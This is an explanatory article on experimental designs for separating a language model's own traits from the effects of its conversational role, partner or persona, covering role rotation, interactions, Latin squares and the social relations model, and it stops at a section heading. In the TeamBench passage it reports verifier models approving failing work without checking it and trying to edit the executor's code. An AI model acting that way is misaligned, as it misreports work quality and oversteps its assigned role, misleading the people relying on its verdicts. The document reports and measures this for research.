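# Experimental designs that separate a language model's own traits from the effects of its conversational role

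## Why a model's behaviour cannot be read apart from its role

Large language models differ in how much they hedge, flatter and find fault in conversation. Researchers often measure these differences by giving models roles and letting them talk to each other. For example, one model proposes and another criticises, or one sells and another buys. A model's behaviour in such a conversation may come from the model itself, its role, its partner, or something said earlier. A few experimental designs exist to separate these causes. Most of the studies that apply them to language models date from 2025 and 2026, but the logic is much older and comes from psychology and statistics.

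Suppose a team builds a system in which model A always criticises plans that model B proposes. After several hundred conversations, the team finds that A raised far more objections than B and reports that A is the sceptical model. Even if the count is correct, this conclusion doesn't follow, because a critic's job is to object, and B might raise just as many objections in that role, or more. B never criticised and A never proposed, so the data can't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from their roles. Statisticians would say that model and role are confounded here because they always vary together.

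A little arithmetic shows how complete the problem is. The psychologist Kurt Lewin wrote behaviour as a function of disposition and situation, and Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, a study of admission and promotion decisions, work with a simplified version in which the two just add up. Say that A averages seven objections per conversation as critic and B averages three as proposer. Then:

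(A's disposition − B's disposition) + (critic's effect − proposer's effect) = 7 − 3 = 4

The difference of four objections gives one equation with two unknowns, the effect of the models and the effect of the roles. The roles could account for all four objections and the models for none, or the roles could account for six, in which case A is the less sceptical model by two. A thousand more conversations would measure the total difference more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from the models and how much from the roles. Only a different pairing of model and role supplies a second equation. Even adding the two effects together is an assumption, since the same role may affect one model more than another, which statisticians call an interaction.

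### How a chat model comes to have a role

A language model continues a given text. To turn this into a conversation, a chat program sends the model the whole exchange so far at every turn, as a list of labelled messages. Each label gives the message's *slot*, its technical position in the chat format. There are usually three slots: system, user and assistant. The assistant slot holds the model's own earlier replies. The program joins the messages into one text, with markers showing where each begins and ends, and the model writes the next assistant message.

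In the ordinary case nothing else passes from one turn to the next. The model's internal parameters stay the same while it talks, and anything it can be said to remember is in the text it receives, its *context*. A *session* is one conversation started with an empty context. Two sessions with the same model therefore share the model and whatever instructions the experimenter repeats, and nothing else. (Some consumer products carry saved notes from one chat into the next, and an experimenter has to switch this off.)

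The system prompt is the message in the system slot. It comes first, and the company or researcher running the application usually writes it. It holds standing instructions, such as "answer in French", "discuss only our products" or "look for flaws in every plan you receive". The last of these assigns a *role*, the part a model is asked to play in a conversation, such as proposer, critic, seller or verifier. Role and slot are easy to confuse because the system prompt often assigns the role, but a researcher can also put the critic's instruction in the opening user message. When two models talk to each other, the software typically passes each one's replies to the other as user messages, so critic and proposer both write from the assistant slot.

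A *persona* is different from a role. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) uses the word for a short description of a person, covering their background, opinions and unchanging characteristics, which a researcher gives a language model to play. For example, a persona might be a sixty-year-old engineer who distrusts new methods. The engineer could propose a plan or criticise one, and would presumably object more than most people in either role, so the experimenter has to account for the persona as another cause of the model's behaviour.

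Even without an assigned role or persona, a model has characteristic ways of responding, called its *default behaviour*. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then train it further on example conversations and on scores for its own answers. This second stage, called *post-training*, turns the general text predictor into an assistant with recognisable manners and produces much of its default behaviour. A model rewarded for polite and careful answers in post-training will probably remain somewhat polite and careful when it later plays a harsh critic, but researchers have to measure how much.

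### The quizmaster experiment

Psychologists had met the same difficulty with people. Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977), in *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes*, brought pairs of students together for a general-knowledge quiz. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the questioner and the other the contestant. The questioner wrote ten difficult questions, put them to the contestant, and said whether each answer was right. Contestants answered about four of the ten correctly. Both students then rated their own and each other's general knowledge relative to their peers. In a control condition, questioners read out questions someone else had written. In a second experiment, observers watched accomplices re-enact the quiz and gave their own ratings.

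The two roles offer very unequal chances to look clever. Questioners draw on whatever they happen to know and never reveal a gap, while contestants can hardly avoid revealing several. Because chance had made the assignment, there was no reason to expect questioners as a group to know more than contestants. Russell (1992), in *The Correspondence Bias*, a thesis on the experiment and its critics, reports the ratings as follows:

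| Who gave the rating | Questioner's knowledge | Contestant's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questioners | average | average |
| Contestants | well above average | well below average |
| Observers | exceptional | average |

Only the questioners, who knew where their questions had come from, fully allowed for the role. Contestants and observers mistook an advantage of the role for a quality of the questioner. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines the general tendency as inferring people's lasting dispositions from behaviour that their situation can entirely explain. The report on the sceptical model A rests on the same inference.

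Researchers still dispute how badly the observers reasoned. Swift and colleagues point out that each observer saw only one questioner and one contestant. Random assignment makes the two groups equal on average, but the members of a particular pair can still differ, and a contestant who fails a run of easy questions may really know less than the questioner. To correct for the role, an observer would have needed to know how many questions a typical contestant gets right. Walker, Christenfeld and Vul ran five studies in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist* and concluded that observers do take the role into account and are surprisingly good at judging how much it helps. In *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect*, Gibbins and Walker favour social norms over faulty thinking as the explanation.

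The effect also has limits. According to Russell, when the psychologists Sumpton and Gregson asked for ratings of knowledge in areas the quiz had not covered, questioners and contestants received almost equal ratings. Russell also ran an experiment with 100 students, varying who had written the questions and how many the contestant got right. The bias disappeared when the experimenter had supplied the questions and the contestant answered six of the ten correctly.

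These objections matter for the psychology of judgement but do little to help the team with the fixed critic. To correct well for a role, an observer needs some idea of how large its effect is, and the team has no data from which to estimate that. The team is also worse placed than the experimenters of 1977, who assigned roles at random. Over many pairs, differences in knowledge tended to average out, so the remaining gap could be attributed to the role. Because the team always made A the critic, A's own traits cannot average out in this way.

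Telling readers that A was the critic may not be enough, because another experiment by Swift and colleagues suggests that people are poor at making such adjustments even with good information. They showed 23 university admissions staff nine fictional applicants, giving each applicant's grade average and the average grade at the applicant's college, and said that the colleges were of similar quality. Three applicants came from colleges with strict grading, three from colleges with middling grading and three from colleges with generous grading. In each group, one applicant was about 0.3 grade points below the college average, one was level with it and one was about 0.3 above, so no group was stronger relative to its classmates. The staff gave places to 72 per cent of applicants from the generous colleges and 12 per cent of those from the strict ones. Some staff may have suspected that the colleges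 with high grades were better despite what they were told, so the figures probably mix a failure to adjust with a reasonable guess. Still, it seems safer to remove the role's effect by design than to rely on a caveat.

The quiz is part of the person–situation debate in personality psychology, over whether character or circumstance does more to determine what people do. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that the idea of broad traits was untenable because measured traits rarely correlated with behaviour above 0.3 or 0.4. Defenders of traits replied that situations have effects about as large when measured on the same scale, and that behaviour averaged over many occasions is much more consistent than single acts. Most researchers now accept that both contribute. One influential view treats a trait as a distribution, in which each person has a typical level and varies around it as situations change.

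Findings about how human behaviour varies across contexts can't be assumed to hold for language models. Harry and Feng, reviewing the personality research, conclude that one person's behaviour varies more across contexts than people vary from one another. When they gave language models fixed personas, the simulated people behaved almost identically in every situation, far more consistently than real people do. The idea of situational strength, from the same literature, transfers more easily. Bold and timid drivers alike stop at a red light, so stopping there reveals little about a driver's boldness. Similarly, if models are instructed to list exactly five flaws in every plan, all of them will tend to list five, so their matching answers are little evidence that the models are alike.

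### Three meanings of "stable"

To call scepticism a trait of model A is to say that it is stable, and that word covers three separate claims.

The behaviour may *recur across sessions*. Chat models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model may produce an outburst of criticism in one conversation and not in the next. Repeated sessions, each started from an empty context with the same instructions, test whether the behaviour recurs.

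The behaviour may *hold across roles*, so that A raises more objections than B whether both are criticising or both are proposing. Role rotation tests for this by repeating the same conversation with the roles reassigned, so that each model occupies each role.

The behaviour may instead persist within one conversation after whatever prompted it has passed. Persistence tests check for this by inserting neutral turns, meant neither to prompt the behaviour nor to discourage it, and then measuring again.

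A behaviour can recur across sessions, hold across roles or last within a conversation, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A model could object heavily in all of 500 sessions as critic, yet turn agreeable when it has its own plan to propose. Its objections would recur reliably but depend on the role. Persistence within a conversation is an especially poor guide to the other two properties, because the model's earlier replies remain in its context. After a harsh opening, a model can stay harsh for fifty turns because each new reply follows harsh text, and a fresh session may show no trace of this. A model could also start out more sceptical than its rivals in every role and session, yet drop the scepticism after ten turns with a friendly partner. Whether that model counts as sceptical depends on its intended use.

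### Model-specific traits and shared tendencies

A behaviour that passes these tests may still not distinguish one model from another. A *model-specific trait* is a tendency that distinguishes one model from others and recurs across roles and sessions, while a *shared tendency* appears in all the models tested. If models A and B both hedge constantly in every role, hedging is a shared tendency, perhaps due to how developers currently train such systems, and is no reason to prefer B over A. A team that tested only A could easily mistake it for a trait specific to A.

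*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a worked case that uses personas instead of the roles in the example above. ANIMASK is a simulation framework that stops a story or script about 50 to 70 per cent of the way through, writes a persona for each main character, and has a language model play the characters from there. The experiment ran 40 stories with each of six models from different providers, for 240 replays in all. The human comparison was the continuation by the story's author, which the models playing the characters never received.

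The framework rests on the same reasoning as the arithmetic about A and B, with a product in place of a sum. Zhang and colleagues write the probability that a model takes an action as proportional to two factors:

probability of the action ∝ (how strongly the persona calls for it) × (how willing the model is to produce it regardless of persona)

A finished story shows only the combined effect of the persona and the model. If a character declines to steal a letter, the persona may not call for theft, or the model may seldom produce it. To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers returned to each of 3,846 decision points, moments when a character makes a choice with consequences. They removed the persona, kept the character's name, location and factual memories, and recorded what the same model did at the same point. An LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' behaviour,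 sorted the actions by how hard the character pushed, from yielding, through holding, pressing and openly opposing, to crossing a line by means such as force, theft or deception. The judge also read each persona, with the character's actual choice hidden, and marked which levels the persona supported.

On three out of four choices, the model without a persona already acted within the range that the persona supported. The persona changed the outcome on fewer than one choice in five. A researcher who checked only whether characters acted in keeping with their personas would have found that they mostly did, and might have credited the personas with behaviour that the models would have produced anyway. This is the reverse of the error about model A. Interviews with the characters during the stories would not have exposed this error. Scores for how well the persona survived averaged between 87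 and 96 out of 100, with a median drift of zero, but a character's score did not predict how much the persona changed its choices.

When the model and persona differed, the model was more cautious. On about one choice in six, it held back where the persona would have pressed on. The replays under all six models also differed from the human continuations in the same way. Their stories were flatter and cooler and left conflicts open, and only seven of the 240 ended with a goal achieved. Caution was therefore a shared tendency in this setting. But under five of the six models, characters still crossed a line about four in five times when their persona called for it. The sixth model is the natural place to look for a model-specific trait.

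The story-level result is less secure than the comparison at decision points, because the same auxiliary models ran the story world in every replay and could have caused some of the common drift. These models decided who acted next, determined the consequences and played the minor characters. The comparison at decision points is less exposed to this problem because the world and the preceding events are identical with and without the persona. However, two quite different actions can get the same label on its five-step scale, so the persona may have changed more than the labels show.

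Role rotation alone would not have revealed this caution. Rotation compares models with one another, so any tendency they all share cancels out when the experimenter subtracts B's score from A's. The experimenter can detect a shared tendency only by comparing the models with something else, such as the human author's text. Finding out whether the tendency was present before roles were assigned requires a condition with no particular role.

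## Rotating models through roles

Role rotation repeats the same conversations with B criticising and A proposing, which gives the team with the fixed critic its missing second equation. Psychologists do much the same when they have each participant serve in every condition. Statisticians call a design *crossed* when every level of one factor occurs with every level of another. In role rotation, the factors are model and role.

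### The procedure

An experimenter first lists the models and roles, writes one instruction for each role, and decides what to count, such as the share of a model's turns that contain a hedge. It helps to fix all this before the first run, because someone who keeps rewording the instruction for the critic role will eventually find a version that makes their preferred model look good.

The next step is to make a table with one cell for each way of assigning models to roles. Three models and two roles give nine cells if a model may talk to a copy of itself, and six if it may not. With copies allowed, three roles require 27 cells for three models and 64 for four. Every cell uses the same topics, so that no model gets only the easy ones.

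If the proposer always opens the conversation, the effect of speaking first can't be separated from the effect of being the proposer. *Counterbalancing* prevents this by having the proposer open half of the sessions in each cell and the critic open the other half. This is harder with some roles, since a critic who speaks first has nothing to criticise. In that case the experimenter can give both models a short written plan before the conversation starts.

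Each cell then runs many times, always in a fresh session. In experiments with people, psychologists have to counterbalance the order of the conditions, because a person who has just played the critic remembers doing so and may be tired or practised when they play the proposer. Fresh sessions make this unnecessary for language models. Shuffling the order of the cells is still sensible, because a company may update a model partway through the experiment without changing its name.

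### Main effects

Suppose the team counts hedges and obtains these rates:

| | As proposer | As critic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Model B | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Average | 25% | 55% | |

In the full table, A hedges 10 points less often than B in either role, and moving either model from proposer to critic adds 30 points. A team that always made A the critic would see only two of the four cells, 50 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, and would wrongly conclude that A hedges 20 points more often. That 20-point gap is the sum of the model difference (−10) and the role difference (+30).

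A *main effect* is the average difference that one factor makes across all levels of the others. The main effect of model is 35 − 45 = −10 points, and the main effect of role is 55 − 25 = 30 points. The team could also work from its two line-ups. With A as critic, the gap between A and B is 50 − 30 = 20. With A as proposer, it is 20 − 60 = −40. Averaging the two gaps gives −10, because the critic's effect counts once in A's favour and once against it and so cancels. Half the difference between the gaps gives 30, the effect of the role. (All this assumes that a model hedges equally often whoever its partner is, which a rotation of only two models can't check.)

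### Interactions

Now suppose the rates had come out differently:

| | As proposer | As critic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 30% | 50% | |

A hedges 20 points less than B as proposer and 20 points more as critic, a difference hidden by their equal averages in the last column. The main effect of role is 20 points, which describes neither model, since A's hedging rises by 40 points from proposer to critic and B's stays the same.

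An *interaction* is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. To calculate it, the team subtracts one model's change between roles from the other's: (60 − 20) − (40 − 40) = 40 points. In the earlier table, the same calculation gives (50 − 20) − (60 − 30) = 0, so one number for each model and one for the role were enough to describe the whole table. When the interaction is large, it makes little sense to ask which model hedges more without naming a role, so a team choosing a critic should compare the models' scores in that role rather than their averages.

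With equal numbers of sessions in every cell, the margin of error on an interaction calculated this way is twice that on a main effect, so measuring the interaction with equal precision takes four times as many sessions. If a small experiment shows no interaction, it may have had too few sessions to detect one.

Some interactions also depend on the unit of measurement. In the first table, the critic's role adds 30 percentage points to both models' rates of hedging, but it multiplies A's odds of hedging by 4 (from 1:4 to 1:1) and B's by 3.5 (from 3:7 to 3:2). The usual statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes use odds, so they would show a slight interaction. A reversal like the one in the second table doesn't depend on the unit, because no rescaling that keeps larger rates larger can change which model has the higher rate in each role.

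Both kinds turn up in studies of language models. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026), an audit of the support that language models offer to caregivers, compares four roles with a default condition. Its analysis splits each feature of the models' language as follows:

feature = baseline + effect of role + effect of model + (role × model) + error

The bracketed term is the interaction. In all four roles, models gave shorter answers with longer sentences than in the default. The size of the role effects varied across model families, but no single family was responsible for the main directions. General statements about these roles therefore hold for the direction of the effects but not for their size.

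The ranking of two models can reverse when conditions change, so that neither shows more of a behaviour throughout. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model reply to a forum post and a second model reply to the first. They counted phrases in the second reply that correct an error or a misunderstanding. In this example, the ranking depends on the model's partner rather than its role. Meta and DeepSeek each trained a version of the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. When Meta's version had replied first, DeepSeek's version used such phrases in 12 per cent of its replies and Meta's in 8 per cent. When a third version, Tülu-3-DPO, had replied first, the figures were 8 per cent for DeepSeek's and 10 per cent for Meta's. These results illustrate a reversal but are weak evidence of one, because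 on these models the phrase count agreed with an LLM judge's reading of the same replies hardly more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.03, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers treat the count as exploratory.

In the party game Werewolf, hidden werewolves kill a villager each night, and the whole village votes each day on whom to exile. One villager, the doctor, tries to guess the next victim and protect them. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest of three models overall but the best at the doctor's guesses, scoring between 0.62 and 1.00 depending on the round. GPT-4.1, the strongest overall, fell from 0.65 on the first day to 0.14 on the second. The overall ranking was therefore a poor guide to which model would do best as doctor, although the opponents may account for part of the gap, since a doctor's success also depends on how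 predictable the werewolves are.

### Saving runs with a Latin square

A full table may cost more than an experimenter can spend. A *Latin square* is a grid in which each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and every column, and it offers a way to run only some of the cells while keeping the roles balanced. For a team in which one model plans, one carries out the plan and one checks the result, the rows can stand for the planner and the columns for the executor. The letter in each cell then names the checker:

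| | A executes | B executes | C executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plans** | A checks | B checks | C checks |
| **B plans** | B checks | C checks | A checks |
| **C plans** | C checks | A checks | B checks |

This design uses nine teams instead of 27. Each model is still the planner in three teams, and across those three it works with every executor once and every checker once. The experimenter can then compare A's average as planner with B's, knowing that both worked with the same executors and checkers.

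A Latin square confounds interactions with main effects. Whenever A plans and B executes in this grid, B also checks. If that team does unusually well, A and B may suit each other as planner and executor, or B may be a good checker, and the nine cells can't separate the two explanations. The experimenter has to assume that interactions are small. If they aren't, they distort the main effects, and the distortion can't be detected from the data. A Latin square therefore suits experiments with several models, expensive sessions and some prior evidence that the effects roughly add. With two models and two roles, the full table has only four cells, so there is no reason to use a Latin square.

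### Six dialogues about one proposal

Cox (2026), in *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures*, used rotation to find out whether different models object to different things. The models debated Viral Collaborative Wisdom, a proposal that borrows from peace studies and treats AI safety as a matter of relationship more than control. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o took turns as proposer, who defends the framework, and responder, who criticises it. Each ordered pair of different models held one twelve-message dialogue, for a total of six dialogues and 72 messages. Claude also served throughout as monitor, rating the exchanges, and as translator, summarising them in plain language.

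The paper's main empirical claim is that the models are complementary critics, each with its own systematic objections, so that testing a proposal on one of them would miss what the others notice. If so, the objections would be a model-specific trait. But the abstract and the results section don't attribute the same objections to the same models:

| Responder | Concern named in the abstract | Concern named in the results |
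|---|---|---|
| Claude | verification | verification |
| Gemini | scalability | bias and scalability |
| GPT-4o | bias | verification and implementation |

Only Claude's entry stays the same. The passage Cox quotes to illustrate GPT-4o's concerns is about scalability, which the abstract assigns to Gemini. The paper later lists verification, scalability and bias as concerns that came up across several dialogues and responders, which looks more like a shared tendency. A plausible common source is the background document of nearly 5,000 words that all participants received, part of which answers common objections to the framework.

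Even a consistent list would have rested on very little evidence. Each model was the responder in only two dialogues, and neither was repeated, so we don't know how much Claude's objections would vary between two sessions with the same proposer. The 72 messages are closer to six observations, because an objection in the responder's first message stays in the context and can shape the ten messages that follow. The paper calls the design full factorial, but it omits same-model pairs, which Cox leaves to future work, and so fills only six of the nine cells.

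A further weakness is that Claude, one of the models under comparison, also rated the exchanges, helped analyse the transcripts and drafted parts of the paper. In a calibration test, three separate instances of Claude identified the same main dynamic in one excerpt. This shows that Claude's ratings are consistent, but the test would not detect a bias shared by all three instances.

Dialogue length is a more promising measure because it needs no judge. The paper gives the total number of characters in each dialogue, and these can be arranged by pair:

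| Pair | First-named model proposes | Second-named model proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 105,251 | 91,471 |
| Claude and GPT-4o | 119,504 | 76,513 |
| Gemini and GPT-4o | 102,636 | 81,447 |

When Claude and GPT-4o swapped roles on the same topic, their dialogue became more than a third shorter. Comparing proposers who faced the same responder puts Claude's dialogues as the longest, then Gemini's, then GPT-4o's. Claude's dialogue was longer than GPT-4o's when Gemini responded and longer than Gemini's when GPT-4o responded, and Gemini's was longer than GPT-4o's when Claude responded. There was only one dialogue for each combination of proposer and responder, so chance could have produced this order, and the totals don't show which speaker wrote the extra text. But each comparison holds the role and the partner constant, while the lists of objections control both less carefully.

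### All 27 teams of three models

The largest rotation of this kind is in *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of software and data tasks for teams of models. The planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the files. The executor edits the files and runs commands but sees only a short brief. The verifier reads the requirements and the finished work, then passes or fails it without changing anything. An automatic grader then tests the work independently.

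Each role runs in its own isolated software environment, which prevents a model from doing another role's job. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues assigned the roles by instruction alone and counted 256 attempts by verifiers to edit the executor's code, against 72 when the environment enforced the roles. The teams' pass rates barely differed (42.7 and 40.5 per cent), so they would not have revealed that verifiers were taking over the executor's work. This matters for rotation because if a model listed as verifier spends its time fixing code, its figures partly reflect how it performs as an executor.

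For the rotation, the researchers took one small commercial model from each of three companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini-3 Flash. They ran all 27 assignments, including the three teams made up of a single model, on 25 tasks. Each task came in three variants, generated by software from different starting numbers, or *seeds*. That makes 75 runs per team and 2,025 in total. Averaging the pass rates that the TeamBench website lists for the 27 teams gives the following:

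| | Teams' pass rate with it as planner | As executor | As verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.5% | 19.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 17.5% | 16.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 16.5% | 16.6% | 15.8% |

Each figure is an average over 675 runs from nine teams, with the other two roles balanced. Haiku leads as executor by about three points, and GPT-5.4 Mini leads as verifier by about two. Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of executor and verifier matters, but their margins of error for the three planners overlap. The executor and verifier gaps should also be read cautiously, because each average is uncertain by about three points in either direction if the runs are treated as independent. The figures also measure the whole team's performance, so they are only indirect evidence about the model in a given role.

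Pass rates appear to differ far more between individual teams than between the averages. Gemini has the lowest average as planner, but it is the planner in both the best of the 27 teams and the two worst. The best team, with Haiku as executor and verifier, has a pass rate of 26.7 per cent, and the two worst have 10.7 per cent. With Haiku as verifier, replacing GPT-5.4 Mini with Gemini as planner raises the pass rate from 14.7 to 26.7 per cent if Haiku executes, but lowers it from 22.7 to 10.7 per cent if GPT-5.4 Mini executes. Taken at face value, a 12-point rise in one case and a 12-point fall in the other amount to an interaction of 24 percentage points.

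The 24-point contrast probably shouldn't be taken at face value. The standard error of such a contrast is about 9 points, so 24 would be impressive if someone had predicted it. But the 27 teams contain 81 contrasts of this form, and one that large will quite often appear among them by chance. The three seeds provide a direct check. Kim and colleagues compared the team rankings between seeds using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.09 to 0.28, so a team's rank under one seed was a poor predictor of its rank under another. Between seeds, 28.9 per cent of the combinations of team and task flipped between passing and failing. For this reason, the researchers rely on the pooled averages.

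The results for all 27 teams also show what an experimenter would have found with a Latin square, which uses only nine. Replacing A, B and C in the grid above with Haiku, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini gives one such set of nine. In it, Haiku is the best planner, with an average of 20.0 per cent against 14.2 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 13.8 for Gemini. Moving each checker along by one letter, so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A, gives nine different teams. Among these, Haiku is the worst planner, with 18.2 per cent against 20.0 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 19.6 for Gemini. Both squares are balanced, and their results differ because of some mixture of interactions and noise. An experimenter who had run only one of them could not have noticed the disagreement.

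### How the verifiers behaved

Pass rates show little about how the verifiers themselves behaved, so Kim and colleagues also compared each verdict with the automatic grader's. A *false accept* is a verdict that approves work the grader fails. Among failing submissions on which the verifier gave a verdict, Gemini approved 77 per cent, Haiku 60 per cent and GPT-5.4 Mini 36 per cent. The opposite error was rarer, and each model rejected fewer than one in five of the submissions that passed. All three models seem to share a tendency to approve bad work, and the size of the gaps suggests a model-specific trait as well. Differences in the teams they checked don't seem to explain the gaps, since every verifier was due to receive work from all nine combinations of planner and executor.

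Many verdicts are missing from the data. Each model served as verifier in 675 runs, but GPT-5.4 Mini delivered a usable verdict in only 553 of them, Haiku in 331 and Gemini in 199. Time limits and software errors account for some of the losses. The remaining verdicts may not be spread evenly across the nine combinations, so the data may lack the balance that the crossed design was meant to provide.

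Kim and colleagues tried counting every missing verdict as a rejection, which lowers the pooled false-accept rate from 49.4 to 22.3 per cent. Applying the same rule to their counts for each model gives about 15 per cent for Gemini, 24 for Haiku and 28 for GPT-5.4 Mini, which reverses the order. This rule is also unfair, because a verifier that never answered would appear perfectly strict. Still, the original order of 77, 60 and 36 depends on what one assumes about more than 900 missing verdicts.

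To check the grader, the researchers also had all three models judge 285 runs as outsiders to the team, with the grader's result hidden. The grader had passed 14 per cent of the runs. Gemini passed 53 per cent, Haiku 11 and GPT-5.4 Mini just under 10. Gemini was therefore lenient as both verifier and judge, as a model-specific trait would require. As verifier, Haiku had approved most of the failing work on which it gave a verdict, often without inspecting the executor's evidence, but as judge it was slightly stricter than the grader. This isn't a clean crossed comparison, because the models read different material in the two jobs and the verifier and judge percentages have different denominators. Still, there is evidence of leniency in two roles for Gemini and in only one for Haiku.

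### Rotation with a single model

An experiment can rotate everything and still give no evidence about differences between models. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of three agents that answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. The software derives the roles from records of earlier teamwork and labels them researcher, analyst and verifier. The aim was to find out whether such a role captures a real pattern of behaviour or is only a new name for "agent 2" or "whoever speaks last".

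The experiment combined three speaking orders, three ways of assigning roles to agents and two versions of the system, giving 18 conditions with 200 questions each, or 3,600 episodes. Within each version, every agent played every role in the early, middle and late parts of the conversation. The analysis then predicted each action, such as searching or answering, from the agent's number and the stage of the conversation. Adding the role reduced the prediction error by 19.1 per cent in one version and 18.7 per cent in the other. (Error was measured by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most.) Researchers searched on 96.6 per cent of their turns, analysts on 85.8 per cent and verifiers on 61.3 per cent. The difference in behaviour between two roles was 48 to 60 times as large as the difference between two agents in the same role.

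The test separates role from seat, as intended, but the last figure cannot show that role matters more than model, because all three agents are the same fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They differ only in their number and seat, so they should behave alike, and the tiny difference between them confirms that they do. To separate role from model, Liu and colleagues would have had to put different models in the three seats and keep the same schedule.

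Role had a large effect on the model's searching habits partly because the model had practised these roles during training and learned to act on them. An ordinary chat model given an unfamiliar role in an instruction might change much less.

Three agents allow six speaking orders and six role assignments, which makes 36 combinations, and the study's schedule covers nine of them for each version. In those nine, the roles speak in only three sequences, all rotations of researcher, analyst, verifier, so an analyst never speaks directly after a verifier. If analysts search often because a researcher has usually just given them new material, an analysis of these data would attribute the habit to the analyst's role. Running the reverse sequences too would have tested this, but would have required twice as many episodes.

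### Limits of rotation

A rotated experiment supports conclusions only about the roles it contains. If A objects less than B both as proposer and as critic, A may still object more as a buyer or a tutor. It helps to choose roles with conflicting goals. *Game Arena* (2026), a set of competitive tests for language models, includes the game Werewolf, in which models must play both the villager, who tries to find the truth, and the werewolf, who has to deceive. A tendency that appears in both of these roles is stronger evidence of a model's own trait than one that appears in both a critic and a reviewer, whose jobs are nearly the same. Even then, two or three roles are a small sample of what people ask models to do, and they are usually chosen for convenience.

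The instructions raise a harder problem, because whoever writes the critic's prompt generally tests it on one model and keeps the wording that works. Another model may need blunter wording to become equally critical. The table would then show an interaction between model and role, with one model changing a great deal as critic and the other hardly at all, even though the difference might come only from the phrasing.

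A role's basic requirements, such as writing commands in the correct format, can also favour some models. Kim and colleagues tested the open Qwen 3 models outside the rotation, and none passed more than 5.6 per cent of tasks in any condition. The models failed mostly because they wrote commands in the wrong format or ran out of room for text. Rotating them through planner, executor and verifier would have produced a complete and balanced table, but the scores would have reflected how well each model handled formatting.

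To check whether prompt wording explains a difference between models, an experimenter can write several versions of each role's prompt and give every version to every model. Ideally, the prompts come from people who have not tuned them on any of the models. If model A is the harsher critic under every version, the wording is an unlikely explanation. If the models' order changes between versions, the interaction depends at least as much on the prompts as on the models. This approach is better than tailoring instructions to each model, which would confound the effects of the instructions with those of the models.

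## Separating a model from its conversation partner

Rotating two models through their roles still leaves one cause uncontrolled. Model A only ever talks to B, and B only ever talks to A. If A hedges less than B in both roles, A may be the more confident model, or B may be a partner that makes others sound confident. Suppose that each model's hedging is its own tendency plus its partner's influence. Then:

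A's hedging − B's hedging = (A's tendency − B's tendency) − (A's influence − B's influence)

Rotating two models through the conversational roles measures only the overall difference in their behavior, which combines each model's own tendencies with its partner's influence. If models hedge more when their partner hedges, the model more inclined to hedge also raises its partner's hedging. This narrows the measured difference, so the rotation understates how different the models are.

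In psychology, a *partner effect* is a change in someone's behaviour caused by the person they are interacting with. *Links between observational measures of children's emotion and reactive versus proactive aggression* gives the example of a child's anger on a playground, which depends partly on how provoking the other children are. The study used a *round-robin* design, in which each child interacted separately with every other member of a small group, usually of four. With three or more models, an experimenter can do the same by running every pair, scoring each speaker separately and recording its partner.

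### The social relations model

David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the standard analysis of such data in the late 1970s, as Kenny (2021) recounts, and named it the *social relations model* after a former department at Harvard. For two chatbots, it splits the score of model i, talking to model j in session k, into five parts:

y(i,j,k) = μ + a(i) + p(j) + r(i,j) + e(i,j,k)

Say that the score is the percentage of i's messages that contain a hedge.

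- μ is the overall mean across all models and partners.
- a(i) is the *actor effect*, or how much more i hedges than the average model, whoever its partner is.
- p(j) is j's partner effect, or how much more than usual other models hedge when they talk to j.
- r(i,j) is the *relationship effect*, or how much more i hedges with j than the first three terms predict.
- e(i,j,k) is error, the variation between sessions of the same pair.

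If the mean is 30 per cent, i's actor effect is +8, j's partner effect is −5 and their relationship effect is +4, then i should hedge in 37 per cent of its messages to j. If i hedges in 40 per cent of them in one session, the error for that session is +3. The same session also gives a score for j talking to i, which has its own equation.

Only the actor effect is a candidate for a model-specific trait in the usual sense, but a partner effect can also be a stable property of a model, since some models may reliably draw flattery out of others. The two effects can be correlated, as when the models that flatter most are also flattered most, which Kenny calls generalised reciprocity. In dyadic reciprocity, model A flatters model B unusually often and B does the same to A.

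A model's average score is not quite its actor effect, because no model in an ordinary round-robin is its own partner and so each faces a slightly different set of partners. *ARRMA*, a paper on behaviour in pairs, gives the correction for n participants:

a(i) = [(n−1)² / n(n−2)] × S(i) + [(n−1) / n(n−2)] × T(i) − [(n−1) / (n−2)] × M

S(i) is i's average score as speaker, T(i) is the average score of those talking to i, and M is the mean of all scores. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* works through an example with six people. Person A averages 5.4 against an overall mean of 4.1, a raw advantage of 1.3. Others average only 3.4 with A, so this advantage is slightly inflated because A never has A as a partner. Correcting for this gives an actor effect of 1.21.

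### How many models and sessions

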